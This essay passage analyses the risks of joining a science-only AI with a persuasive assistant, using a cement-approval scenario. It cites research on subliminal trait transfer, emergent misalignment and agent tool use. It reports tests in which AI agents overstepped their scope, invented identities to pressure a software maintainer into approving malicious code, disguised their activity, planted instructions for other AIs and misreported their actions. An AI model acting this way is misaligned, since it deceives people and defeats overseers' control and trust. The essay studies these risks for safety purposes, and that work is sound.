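A search guided by measurements can overfit to them, much as a search guided by a committee overfits to the committee. For example, a cement's strength after two days is a poor guide to how it will hold up in its tenth winter. The measurement-guided search also can't learn that builders hate the new cement. A reasonable compromise would let a complaint through once an engineer has restated it as something to measure, such as setting time in the cold, but keep out votes that come without such a restatement. The project could also reserve a final panel whose verdicts never influence any design.

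### Calling the science-only AI as a tool

So far the assistant has acted as an intermediary between people and the science-only AI. It could also use the science-only AI directly, as part of its own plan.

General models already use scientific software in this way. *AI for Biologists* (2026) describes an agent that receives a question, plans an analysis, writes and runs code, calls a specialised scientific model, checks the results and returns to the user when it needs a decision. Since late 2024, a common standard called the Model Context Protocol has made it easy to connect agents to such models. Once somebody has made a scientific model available through this standard, any compatible agent can call it, and the call need not include the agent's goal.

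Several studies compare such combinations with one of their parts alone. *LLEMA* (2025) joined a language model to an evolutionary search, chemical rules and programs that predict a material's properties. On 14 materials-design tasks, the combination found suitable candidates more often than specialised generators or language models alone, although the evidence comes mostly from predicted properties, not experiments. *CheMatAgent* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave a language model 137 chemistry tools and reported significantly better results on chemistry questions and discovery tasks. In *Accelerated Inorganic Materials Design with Generative AI Agents*, Takahara, Mizoguchi and Liu (2025) had a language model steer a crystal-structure generator and a property predictor towards the user's targets.

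*Protein Design with Agent Rosetta* (Teneggi, 2026) connected a language model to Rosetta, a physics-based protein design program. The pair matched specialised models and human experts on standard designs. It did about as well with unusual building blocks, where the specialised machine-learning models fail. Prompts alone often failed to produce valid Rosetta commands, so the result depended on the environment the researchers had built around the program.

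The advantage varies. *Coupling Language Models with Physics-based Simulation for Synthesis of Inorganic Materials* (2026) compared a language model with a classical search algorithm on four problems, using the same simulator for both. Both methods solved two of the problems. The language model examined around ten possibilities per attempt, orders of magnitude fewer than the classical search, but before the researchers tuned its prompts it succeeded in only two of ten attempts at one problem and four of ten at the other. In *MADE*, Malik, Doherty and colleagues (2026) tested systems that look for stable new materials with a budget of 50 evaluations. A pipeline with a specialised generator and a specialised ranking model made discoveries 6.4 times as fast as random search. Adaptive planning mattered more in their tests as the space of possible materials grew, which suggests that a general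 planner adds most on hard problems.

Some of this work concerns fields where designs could do serious harm. In *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026) tested 15 leading models on tasks involving specialised biological design tools. Seven refused every task. The others varied a lot and planned inconsistently, but Cai and colleagues concluded that current models can substantially lower the barriers to this kind of design. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise notes that general agents can now operate specialised tools, which opens those tools to less skilled users.

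None of the tools in these studies is a general science-only AI, and the language models brought their own scientific knowledge. The studies still show that a narrow system with no goals and little knowledge of people can help carry out somebody else's plan. In the cement case, the assistant could ask the science-only AI for a recipe, notice that the insurer is worried about cracks, and request a version that performs well in the insurer's favourite test. The science-only AI would receive two ordinary chemistry problems, and the assistant could write to the insurer the same afternoon.

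The obvious way to keep the two systems from acting as one is to leave them unconnected and have a person submit every request. That person can ask what each request is for if there are 20 a month, but at 500 a day is probably approving them without checking. Refusals by the assistant are a weaker protection, because eight of the 15 models that Cai and colleagues tested did not refuse every request.

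Even a strict separation may not last. *ReproBAIT* (2026) asked general coding agents to rebuild specialised scientific models from the papers that describe them. On one molecule-design task, the rebuilt models scored between 99.2% and 101.6% of the original's result. The agents were less reliable on other tasks, and one returned a lookup table of known structures instead of training a model. But if an assistant can build a reasonably good copy of a scientific model, keeping it away from the original achieves less. In that case an assistant that already thinks about people builds the scientific AI, which is the reverse of Hubinger's worry that a confined scientific AI might build a model that thinks about people.

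### Training one system on the other's outputs

Developers often train one model on text written by another, since such text is cheap and plentiful. An assistant could write thousands of practice problems for the science-only AI, or explain to it why builders rejected its earlier recipes. The assistant could also learn chemistry from problems the science-only AI has solved. Training in either direction would give one model some of both abilities, which the combined system had previously kept in separate models.

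Developers could try to filter out everything about people. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that this may not be enough. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any reply containing anything except numbers and separators, then train a "student" model on the rest. The student never sees the instruction about cats, but when asked for its favourite animal, in some cases it names the cat far more often than before training. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in several OpenAI models and in a smaller open model.

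They found no such transfer between models that had started from different bases. Their theory explains why a shared base helps, and a simplified version of it is short. Let *d* be the small change to the base model's weights (its adjustable numbers) that gave the teacher its trait. On a prompt *x*, this changes the teacher's output by about *J<sub>x</sub>d*, where *J<sub>x</sub>* records how strongly each output responds to each weight. A student that starts from the same base and takes one small step towards the teacher's outputs changes its own weights in proportion to the average of *J<sub>x</sub>*<sup>T</sup>*J<sub>x</sub>d*. The overlap between this step and *d* is proportional to

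average of ‖*J<sub>x</sub>d*‖²,

which can't be negative. The student therefore moves at least partly in the teacher's direction, even if no prompt mentions cats. A student with a different base has a different *J<sub>x</sub>*, and nothing then guarantees any overlap.

Later studies disagree about how firm this limit is. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested number lists between two model families, in both directions, and found no transfer. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found some. When teacher and student were the same small model, 97% of training runs gave the student a stronger preference than any student in the comparison group. When the models differed in their starting weights and the order of their training data, 19% did, and the typical gain in those runs was less than one percentage point, compared with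 35 when the models were the same.

However, companies often train a student on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, not just its finished text. Tang and colleagues used this method to pass a preference for an animal between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. Part of that signal was hardly hidden, since the probabilities covered the animals' names. Removing those names greatly weakened the effect in a related test. They also cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary text that researchers had filtered.

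Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. In their experiments it vanished when they retrained all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA, a method that uses less computation by training only a small add-on. It also depended on the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when those instructions matched the ones from its training, but in only 13% when the researchers left them out. The untrained model mentioned wolves in 9%. Tang and colleagues did find transfer when they retrained all the weights of another model, so the question is still unsettled.

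Most of these experiments involve trivial traits, and they leave some doubt about what the student has learned. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that a student of an owl-loving teacher may have acquired the preference, or the concept of an owl may only have become more accessible to it. *Beyond Owls* (2026) instead tested a skill, counting the letters in words, which the teacher did with 97.6% accuracy. A student trained on the teacher's answers to 11,000 unrelated requests improved on its starting accuracy of 26.6% but stayed far below the teacher. A student with a different base model gained nothing.

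Hidden transfer is therefore a modest worry for the cement project if developers trained the science-only AI from scratch on physics and chemistry, because it would share no base model with an assistant trained on human text. Hidden transfer is most likely if a company makes both systems from one language model to save money, but that science-only AI would contain a great deal of information about people before the assistant sent it anything. Open transfer is the more serious problem, because a thousand explanations of why builders refused a recipe would teach the science-only AI a lot about builders. The simplest way to prevent transfer is a rule that neither system trains on the other's outputs, and that the science-only AI trains only on laboratory measurements and problems that ordinary software generates.

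### A channel is not an agent

Sceptics can fairly reply that these channels only pass messages. A chemist and a salesman who exchange notes don't become one mind. If the assistant and the science-only AI share no goal, and neither remembers the last exchange, it is hard to see what would pursue a plan across both.

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) found that groups of language models became a stable, goal-directed unit only when their prompts told them to reason about one another. A science-only AI should be bad at that, because its developers have tried to keep reasoning about other minds out of it.

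*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) counts a group as one agent when treating its joint behaviour as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts what it does. The paper proves that, under certain technical conditions, a group is not an agent in any interesting sense if each member keeps the same policy however the others' policies change. Two finished systems could have fixed policies in this sense if nobody retrains, reconnects or adjusts them.

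The same framework shows how two parts can act as one agent without sharing a goal. In actor-critic learning, a common design, one part, the critic, tries to predict how much reward an action will bring. The other part, the actor, picks actions with high predictions. The critic's only goal is accuracy and the actor's is a high prediction, yet Jørgensen and colleagues prove for a simple case that together they act to maximise the reward itself. The arrangement for screening recipes has much the same structure. The assistant tries to predict the committee's votes accurately and the science-only AI looks for recipes with high scores, so together they pursue votes even though neither has that goal.

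Whether two systems act as one depends heavily on how people join them. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much pollution to allow. Under two voting rules, treating each country as a single agent predicted the outcomes well, with errors 95% and 89% smaller than those of a simple baseline. Under a third rule, which let one randomly chosen citizen decide, this approach predicted worse than the baseline. So sceptics are right that exchanging messages doesn't make two systems into an agent, but the lack of a common goal doesn't show that the pair is harmless.

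The missing memory also offers limited reassurance. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) measures agency by whether a system takes goal-directed actions, models their outcomes and adapts when circumstances change. It argues that a system can do this through the interactions of much simpler parts. In the cement project, a folder of rejected recipes could serve as the memory, and a sales target on the manager's wall could serve as the goal. The combined system can also do harm without being an agent. A committee that has seen only five flattering results out of 20 will make the same mistake whether or not anything intended that mistake.

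### Bad aims and ordinary incentives

Much of the danger in these channels doesn't require a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues aims its developers didn't intend. A perfectly loyal assistant that writes tasks will pass on information about the builders, because they asked it to. Only deliberate smuggling, such as hiding a description of the committee in the last digits of the targets, requires an assistant with aims of its own, and probably a science-only AI that can use the message.

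Flattering presentations and feedback from votes can arise even more easily. El and Zou's simulated markets suggest that a producer who pays for signed orders will get letters that win signatures. The feedback loop can form if a manager asks the team to stop submitting recipes that the committee always rejects. Nobody involved has to want a bad cement, and testing the assistant for hidden goals would find nothing.

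The risk from tool access depends most on the assistant's aims. Companies will connect the systems for convenience, and with an honest assistant and honest users the usual result is faster chemistry. Honest mistakes would still spread further, but the worst outcomes require harmful intent, which could come from a misaligned assistant or from a person who gives a loyal one a harmful task. The risk from training on outputs depends partly on aims. Companies have reason to do it just to save money, and skills or knowledge about people can pass between the systems without any bad intent, but a harmful disposition can pass only if one of the systems already has it.

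## The case for a narrow adoption role

Defenders of the assistant can accept that these channels exist and still want to pair it with the science-only AI. They think an assistant with modest abilities, a short list of jobs and no control over that AI would have little that is dangerous to send through the channels, and that public bodies would catch much of any dangerous material it did send. They offer four arguments of unequal strength.

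### Ordinary skill with people

Inventing the cement takes new chemistry, but getting people to use it takes work that sales engineers, trade lawyers and committee clerks already do every week, most of them without unusual talent. The assistant therefore needs to be only about as good with people as they are, and it can be much weaker overall than the science-only AI. It may need even less skill, since a leaflet did at least as well as a chatbot in one of the vaccine trials.

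A weak assistant would also be easier to oversee. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the paper in which Bengio and colleagues propose a Scientist AI, would use that AI as a guardrail. It would estimate the chance that another system's proposed action causes harm, and block the action if the chance is too high. A guardrail has to be at least as capable as the system it guards, which is easier to arrange when that system is weak. (The science-only AI couldn't do this job, because judging whether a letter will mislead a builder takes knowledge of builders.)

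However, explaining a discovery takes more than skill with people. A builder may ask whether the cement will carry a load after three days at 2°C with local sand. An assistant that doesn't understand the chemistry must guess or refer the question to an engineer. Referral works well enough for cement. But honestly explaining something like atom-by-atom manufacturing would require a system that understands the science nearly as well as the one that produced it and can predict what a committee of non-specialists will get wrong. Such a system would be close to a single general AI. The case for a narrow adoption role therefore holds for modest inventions but weakens as inventions become more important.

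Even for cement, somebody would have to deliberately choose an assistant that is weak at persuasion. AI can already out-persuade expert humans in conversation, and a producer that settles for less will be competing with firms that don't. Even an assistant with ordinary skill can mislead many people, because it runs in thousands of copies. A salesman who talks to eight builders a day and misleads one in 20 misleads two in a five-day week. At the same rate, an assistant that talks to 8,000 builders a day misleads 2,000 a week.

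### Two systems and no single planner

Another argument holds even if both systems are very capable. Neither one can both invent a technology and persuade people to use it, whereas a single general AI could do both and plan each with the other in mind.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) makes a detailed case for dividing abilities among systems. It describes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of task-focused systems that together could do anything a single general agent could, including building new systems. No one service needs every ability. Drexler's sketch of an engineering-design service closely resembles the cement project. A conversational layer turns what people say into an informal description of what they want, and a second layer turns that into technical specifications. A core then generates designs, simulates them and scores them against the specifications.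 No layer has the job of improving itself or steering the wider world.

This structure lets developers test each part alone, limit what information it receives and keeps, and have independent systems criticise one another's proposals. Drexler also expects people to keep making the big decisions, because a system that could make excellent decisions could just as well suggest excellent options.

He doesn't support the science-only restriction, though. He wants designers to use predictions of human approval and disapproval, so that the process drops plans people would hate and includes features everyone expects. He also warns that coupled services might start to behave like an agent that nobody intended. His report therefore supports dividing the work, but not withholding knowledge about people from one half, and he doesn't promise that the division will last.

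In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that competition will favour AIs that act on their own (agents) over AIs that only answer questions (tools). Part of his argument is that if people account for a share *h* of the time a process takes, making everything else instantaneous speeds the process up by a factor of at most 1/*h*. Suppose an engineer passes builders' complaints to the science-only AI, and this takes nine days of a ten-day cycle. An infinitely fast AI would make the cycle only about 1.1 times as fast. Removing the engineer would make it ten times as fast, so a producer with competitors would have a reason to do that.

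Gwern also argues that agents learn better, because a system that can choose its next experiment learns more from the same resources than one that waits for data. Choosing experiments would give the science-only AI control over kilns and test mixes, which isn't very alarming, but the assistant would be trying different letters on builders to see which ones work.

*Tools want to become agents* describes a more direct route. When someone asks a tool for the best plan within their resources, the tool is itself an unusually effective resource, so the best plan may be to use it as an agent. If the producer asks for the quickest way to get the cement approved, an entirely honest assistant might suggest that the assistant itself write to the committee and query the science-only AI overnight.

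But Gwern's arithmetic supports the defenders wherever something other than people causes the delay. Suppose a new standard takes 1,100 days, mostly because the cement has to sit through three winters, and people spend 30 of those days passing messages. Eliminating those 30 days saves less than 3%. Drexler similarly argues that speed matters for financial trading and missile defence, but that people choosing a long-term strategy have time to compare the options. The pressure to join the two systems should therefore be weak around the committee and strong in the design loop, where complaints and recipes go back and forth. Unfortunately, the design loop is also where the assistant's knowledge of people would shape the inventions. Keeping the systems separate there requires an enforced rule, because joining them would be more convenient.

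### Limits on the role

The third argument is that developers can restrict what the assistant does, even if it is capable and the two systems exchange some information. Bengio and colleagues offer some support for this. They argue that a dangerous agent needs the ability to act in the world, goals, and the intelligence to pursue them well, and that removing any one of these would remove most of the risk that people lose control. They think narrow agents "might be operated safely" if limited capabilities keep this risk small enough, and that developers can reduce it further by restricting an agent's actions to its own field, such as driving a car.

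An adoption assistant does not fit this description well. Bengio and colleagues say that a narrow AI could not escape human control by itself, but they assume that its developers chose a field that doesn't require expert knowledge of things like persuasion and hacking, and persuasion is the assistant's field. They also warn that narrow agents with complementary skills could collude, and inventing things and getting people to accept them are highly complementary skills. Because the assistant needs its knowledge of people, developers have to limit mainly its goals and powers.

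The simplest limit is a fixed list of tasks. The assistant may explain test results, answer builders' technical questions and draft the amendment, and nothing else. This prevents it from learning a secret as a mediator and then using that secret as a drafter, which is how the one-winter requirement got into the rule. But the list doesn't control how the assistant does a permitted task, so it allows a frightening answer to a builder's question as well as an honest one. It also doesn't remove any of the assistant's abilities. Drexler expects systems optimised for a bounded task to have "no spare time to daydream about world domination", but a general assistant restricted to a list of tasks has not been optimised in that way.

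A ban on rewarding the assistant for adoption would change what it is optimised for. Drexler distinguishes advice optimised to produce a result from advice optimised to produce a result *if the client takes it*. Let *V*(*a*) be the value of following advice *a*, and *p*(*a*, *m*) the chance that the client follows it after reading message *m*. An adviser giving the first kind of advice maximises *p*(*a*, *m*)*V*(*a*), so it gains by choosing messages that raise *p*, while one giving the second kind maximises *V*(*a*) alone.

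Suppose cement A is worth 10 to a builder and cement B is worth 6. With a plain letter, she accepts A 30% of the time. With a high-pressure letter, she accepts A 50% of the time and B, which is easier to sell, 90% of the time. The adviser whose score depends on her accepting gets 3 for the plain letter about A, 5 for the high-pressure letter about A and 5.4 for the one about B, so it sends the high-pressure letter about B, the worse cement. The other adviser recommends A and scores 10 whichever letter it sends.

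Under the ban, the second adviser has no reason to manipulate the builder, but that last figure also shows that it has no reason to avoid doing so. Developers therefore still need a separate standard for the letter, such as accuracy. Buyers can also bring the reward back without anyone training on it. If a producer tries three assistants and keeps the one that wins the most orders, it has selected for persuasion. Drexler expects competition to have this effect and notes that the most appealing advice will often be harmful.

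Developers could also require a source for every factual claim, either a line in the science-only AI's output or a published test. This would catch invented studies and wrong numbers, but not omissions. Gwern relays researcher Stuart Armstrong's warning that a tool's summary may leave out the drawback people care about most, or present a suggestion as attractively as possible. A fixed section on the new cement's disadvantages, with an engineer deciding what the assistant must cover, would help more than adding more citations.

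With disclosure, each letter states that an AI wrote it, who is paying for it and what the payer wants. This prevents the assistant from posing as an independent engineer or as five satisfied customers. However, as the persuasion research indicated, an AI label alone does little to make a message less persuasive, and a statement of motive probably helps more. Disclosure also depends on an accurate record of what the assistant did, so a system that misreports its actions undermines disclosure.

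A named human author would sign each document and answer for it. The committee would have somebody to question, and the author would have a reason to read before signing. The weakness is that one person can check only a limited number of letters. If it takes two minutes to check a claim, a letter with 12 claims takes 24 minutes, and one person can check 20 letters in an eight-hour day. With 37 claims per letter, the unrestricted AI's average per conversation, that person can check six. Gwern expects people to check less as they come to trust a tool, and to lose the skill they would need to correct it. In "advanced chess", people played with the help of programs and at first chose most of the moves themselves. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

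Developers could deny the assistant access to the science-only AI, so that it sees only finished results and engineers write all the tasks. This stops the assistant from setting targets or using the science-only AI as a tool, though it can still present the results misleadingly. An engineer can also undo the separation by copying the assistant's requests into the science-only AI and copying the replies back. Bengio and colleagues point out that a user could turn even their non-agentic system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do and carrying out the answers.

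The last limit is that the assistant has no power to act. It writes drafts, and a person decides whether to send them. This is probably the most valuable limit, because it works regardless of the assistant's goals or how much it knows about people. But Drexler notes that a system that only gives advice still affects the world through its clients. Gwern gives the example of navigation apps, which control no traffic lights but change traffic because so many drivers follow their directions.

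### Whether roles hold

Some of these limits are physical or organisational, such as having no way to send a letter. Others are only instructions, and the assistant may stop following them when the work gets difficult. Tests of leading models in 2026 gave this objection a good deal of support.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with AI agents. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged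 the agent, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI has found no real-world harm.

The agent's assignment was technical, and nobody had asked it to persuade anyone. It tried to influence a person because that seemed like a way to complete the assignment. A fixed list of tasks is meant to rule this out.

AISI had created unusually permissive conditions, with open internet access, the developers' safety filters switched off and no specific instruction against deceiving people. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge look impossible to solve within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed. AISI isn't sure when the agents understood that their actions were real. The 8% of runs affected is also a poor estimate of a general rate, because most of the actions came from one sustained line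 of activity, and later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. AISI was investigating its own test, though it planned an outside review. Scientific American reported that AISI declined interview requests.

AISI's later tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra suggest that telling agents what is off limits isn't enough. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks through the software supply chain in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on a smaller set. In some tests Astra continued even though its instructions stated that anything not listed was out of scope. Sometimes it recognised in its reasoning that an action was out of scope and went ahead anyway, on the grounds that the action was harmless or not explicitly forbidden.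 AISI ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and Astra may have behaved differently because it recognised that it was in a simulation.

OpenAI found related problems in its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and in September 2026 shelved its planned October release. Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got around a block on internet access, involved a different model. It is reassuring that OpenAI looked for the problem and held the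 model back, but these reports don't include how often the failures occurred.

According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, the same model had become better at finishing difficult tasks instead of stopping short. Jain said it remains hard to balance this persistence against staying within the permitted scope. An adoption assistant would have the same problem, because the producer wants it to keep trying after a builder says no, which is often when explanation turns into pressure.

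Training an assistant only for adoption work might not keep it narrow. Betley and colleagues (2025) found in *Emergent Misalignment* that narrow training can have broad effects. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the model supplied code with security holes and didn't mention them. The trained model then gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to code, such as claiming that AI should enslave humans. It did this about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, and the original model never did. The effect disappeared when the training examples contained the same code but the user had asked for insecure code for a security class, so the apparent deception seems to have caused it.

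Training an assistant on honest letters to builders shouldn't have this effect. But if a firm trains its assistant on the letters that won the most orders, El and Zou's results suggest that some of those letters may be misleading. The resulting damage might extend beyond sales.

All the agents in AISI's tests had tools, could take many steps between human checks, and were assigned to break into something. An assistant that only drafts text can't open a false account or post from it, so the 8% and 29.2% figures don't show how often its drafts would mislead readers. The persuasion experiments are better evidence on that, because their models also produced only text.

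Some of the behaviour could still carry over. A drafter can write a letter that poses as an independent engineer's, and only the person who sends it can stop the deception. Its text could also influence other AI systems, since officials may well ask an AI tool to summarise a draft amendment. AISI found an agent trying to plant instructions for other AI systems to execute. A drafter that treats whatever isn't forbidden as allowed would also cause trouble, because no instruction can list every fact that would be misleading to leave out.

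The case for a limited role is fairly strong if the limits are mainly physical and a person has time to read each draft, but weak if the limits are mostly written instructions to a capable agent. Gwern's argument about speed is a reason to expect firms to drift from the first arrangement to the second.

### Hearings, courts and rival experts

The fourth argument holds even if the assistant departs from its role. If it writes a misleading amendment and the named author signs it, the amendment still has to get through a comment period and a hearing, and perhaps a court case. Societies developed these procedures to deal with biased advocates long before AI existed. A rival producer can pay for its own frost tests, an independent engineer can testify, and a judge can throw out a rule that the agency can't justify. They only have to find what is wrong with the text, so they don't need to know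 what happened inside the assistant.

AI can also help people check proposals. Drexler argues that independent AI systems could review and attack each other's proposals, and that this would keep working even if their abilities far exceeded those of humans. He also proposes that AI report a design's possible failures to users and regulators.

The attempted attack on the software project gives this argument some support, because ordinary review stopped it. One person refused to approve the code, and another suspected that some code was malicious and opened it in an isolated environment where it could do no damage.

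But AISI also says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Mitchell (2026), in *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code*, reports that the incident led security specialists to warn against approval processes that rely on one person's judgement. For example, if one reviewer catches 90% of bad submissions and 20 arrive, the chance of catching them all is 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or 12%. With two such reviewers whose mistakes are unrelated, it is 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or 82%. A second reviewer helps a great deal, but an assistant can add submissions far more easily than a committee can add reviewers. Hearings and comment periods have worked partly because a plausible submission used to take somebody days to write.

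These procedures also leave out much of the assistant's work. The amendment gets a hearing, but letters to builders and terms that the parties settle in private don't. Courts usually act late, so if the cement crumbles after ten winters, it will be under many houses before anyone sues. The people living in those houses probably never heard about the committee meeting. The fourth argument therefore works well for public rules but quite poorly for private sales.

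A further complication is that Drexler himself expects AI to greatly increase the scale of deception for profit and power, and thinks effective countermeasures will probably need AI that can influence large audiences too. In that case the rival producer, the insurer and the committee would each want an assistant. Several human-facing AIs working for opposed parties would be a better check than one, but only if they don't share blind spots. If they all run on the same company's model, hearing from all four may help the committee no more than hearing from one.

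## Comparing four ways to divide the work

A narrow adoption role looks safer than a single general AI but riskier than a staff of careful people, so our assessment of it depends on what it would replace. The cement producer could choose among four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who invents the cement | Who gets people to use it |
|---|---|---|
| A | The science-only AI | People |
| B | The science-only AI | People, helped by an assistant in a narrow adoption role |
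| C | The science-only AI, whenever the assistant calls it | A general assistant |
| D | One general AI system | The same system |

In B, the assistant works through a short list of tasks and can't reach the science-only AI. In C, it can use that AI as a tool for its own plans, and every channel between the two systems is open. C and D are more alike than they seem, because in both a system that understands people can get new technology on request.

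### How much of the benefit each arrangement keeps

The benefit of the restriction is the risk that A avoids compared with D. If *R*<sub>X</sub> is the risk of arrangement X, the share of that benefit which X keeps is

(*R*<sub>D</sub> − *R*<sub>X</sub>) / (*R*<sub>D</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>).

A always scores 100% and D always scores 0%. In an invented example, A carries 1 unit of expected harm, B carries 3, C carries 11 and D carries 15. A avoids 14 units compared with D. B avoids 12 of those 14, so it keeps 86% of the benefit, while C avoids only 4 and keeps 29%.

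The share of the benefit that B loses is its extra risk over A (2 units) divided by the whole benefit (14 units), so it depends heavily on how much the restriction reduces risk. Christiano doubted that the restriction would do much. If he is right and D carries only 4 units of risk, A avoids just 3, and the same 2 extra units from using an assistant would cancel two-thirds of that smaller benefit.

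C's share of the benefit could even be negative. Garrabrant thought that a system that has to discover reasoning for itself might contain more unwanted optimisers and be harder to follow. C has such a system as well as an assistant that knows a lot about people, so it might be worse than a single general AI. At 17 units, its share would be −14%, and the developers would have done better to build D.

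B may also turn into C, since every request that an engineer passes on by hand slows the producer down. If this happens early with probability *p*, B's expected risk is 3(1 − *p*) + 11*p*, or 3 + 8*p*, and it keeps (12 − 8*p*)/14 of the benefit. A 50% chance of turning into C lowers B's share of the benefit from 86% to 57%, and above a 62.5% chance B keeps less than half. Raising B's own risk from 3 units to 4 only lowers its share to 79%. Whether B's limits last therefore matters more than small differences in how safe they are at the start.

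### If assistants exist anyway

Companies have already put general assistants into wide use, and they won't withdraw them because one laboratory has built a science-only AI. Some of the harm those assistants cause will happen whichever arrangement the cement producer picks. Defenders of the assistant can reasonably object to a comparison that attributes that harm to the producer's choice.

If the assistants that people would use anyway carry 4 units of risk, the total risk rises to 5 for A, 7 for B and 19 for D. C stays at 11 because its total already includes a general assistant. B still keeps 86% of the safety benefit, and C now keeps 57%.

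B's share doesn't change because the formula uses only differences, and adding 4 to A, B and D doesn't change the differences between them. C's share rises because less of its risk is new. For example, its 11 units might consist of 1 for the science-only AI, 4 for the assistant and 6 for connecting them. If the assistant is running anyway, choosing C over A adds only the 6 units for the connection, where before it added 10.

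This counts in C's favour, but the 57% depends on a generous way of counting. It assumes that people already use C's assistant and that D's general system is an additional one. A company might well build D by giving its existing assistant some chemistry work. In that case, D's total should also leave out the 4 duplicate units and stay at 15, which lowers C's share to 40% and B's to 80%.

A is also hard to find in practice because of the existing assistants. A sales engineer who writes to builders, or an official who answers public comments, may already use a general assistant to write first drafts, as some congressional and agency staff do. These workers have no fixed task list, and nobody checks what they paste into the assistant. If this informal use adds 3 units to A, A has 8 units, compared with 7 for B.

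| What the count includes | A | B | C | D | B keeps | C keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cement project alone | 1 | 3 | 11 | 15 | 86% | 29% |
| Assistants in use anyway, including C's | 5 | 7 | 11 | 19 | 86% | 57% |
| Assistants in use anyway, including C's and D's | 5 | 7 | 11 | 15 | 80% | 40% |
| Assistants in use anyway, including C's, and A's staff use them informally | 8 | 7 | 11 | 19 | 109% | 73% |

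A share above 100% means the narrow role is safer than the staff it replaces. In other words, the realistic alternative to a supervised assistant may be an unsupervised one. That seems to me a better argument for B than any argument about how harmless its assistant would be.

The argument proves less about C. Today's assistants have no science-only AI to call, so the 6 units for the connection would be new no matter how many assistants there are. The 4 units also aren't fixed, because the total will rise if a thousand producers each decide that one more assistant makes no difference.

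The share kept also doesn't show how much risk remains. Counting only the project's risk, A avoids 14 of D's 15 units, or 93%. With assistants in wide use, A still avoids 14 units of risk, but D's total rises to 19, so the share avoided falls to 74%.

Nobody has measured any of these totals, and A's first unit is a guess about a machine that doesn't exist. Researchers have measured how far a conversation shifts opinions and how often agents leave their scope in tests. To turn those results into expected harm, they would still need to know how many decisions the assistant influences, how often a false claim gets past engineers and hearings, and how much damage follows when it does. Putting everything in one unit also assumes that people can compare the harm from a misled committee with the harm from an AI that escapes control.

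The risk of connecting the two systems is probably the most important unknown, since it makes up more than half of C's total. Researchers could study a small version of it now. They could give a language model the job of getting a material approved, with and without free access to a materials-design tool, and count the bad designs that reviewers approve in each case.

### The cost of leaving adoption to people

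A could be the safest arrangement but still a poor choice if good inventions go unused. In their 2021 conversation, Ngo told Yudkowsky he doubted that AI's effects would arrive in many sudden jumps, because people would always be "filling in the gaps of whatever AIs can't do". He thought culture had produced a sudden jump in human abilities because people had no other intelligent species to learn from gradually.

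Ngo was talking about the pace of change, not recommending that people do all the adoption work. But his point applies to A, which depends on this kind of gap-filling. The sales engineers, trade lawyers and committee clerks already exist, and the cement is one new thing for them to work with.

Yudkowsky agreed that people would fill the gaps but was more pessimistic about the result. He expected AI that falls short of full generality to support industries where people still do most of the work and the AI does one thing better. The owners would take their profits and attempt nothing more ambitious. He also expected the law to block most of the larger gains. In his view, the economy could already be twice its size if it were legal to build houses and hire people, and AI might raise that potential to four times without making any of the growth legal. Companies would use narrow AI where regulation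 is light, such as in artificial romantic companions, which would not help mining or steel production.

Yudkowsky gave these multiples off the cuff, but they imply that the pressure to bring in an assistant would grow with every discovery A produced. If actual output is 1 and possible output is 2, the barriers block 1 unit of output. If AI raises possible output to 4 and the law stays the same, they block 3 units, which would triple the reward for anyone who could get the rules changed.

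It is less clear that an assistant in a narrow role could collect the reward. B would help if a building code is out of date because nobody has had time to draft an amendment, but a better draft won't change much if residents or established firms like the code as it is. Somebody has to persuade them, and an assistant that could do that against determined opposition is the kind of system the restriction was supposed to avoid.

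How much is lost by choosing A also depends on the invention. Let *v* be the benefit of having the invention a year earlier, in the same units as risk, and *t* the number of years the assistant saves. B is worth its 2 extra units of risk if *vt* is greater than 2. In the earlier example of a new standard, an assistant could save at most 30 days, so *v* would have to be above 24, which is more than the entire risk of D. On those numbers, the cement producer should choose A.

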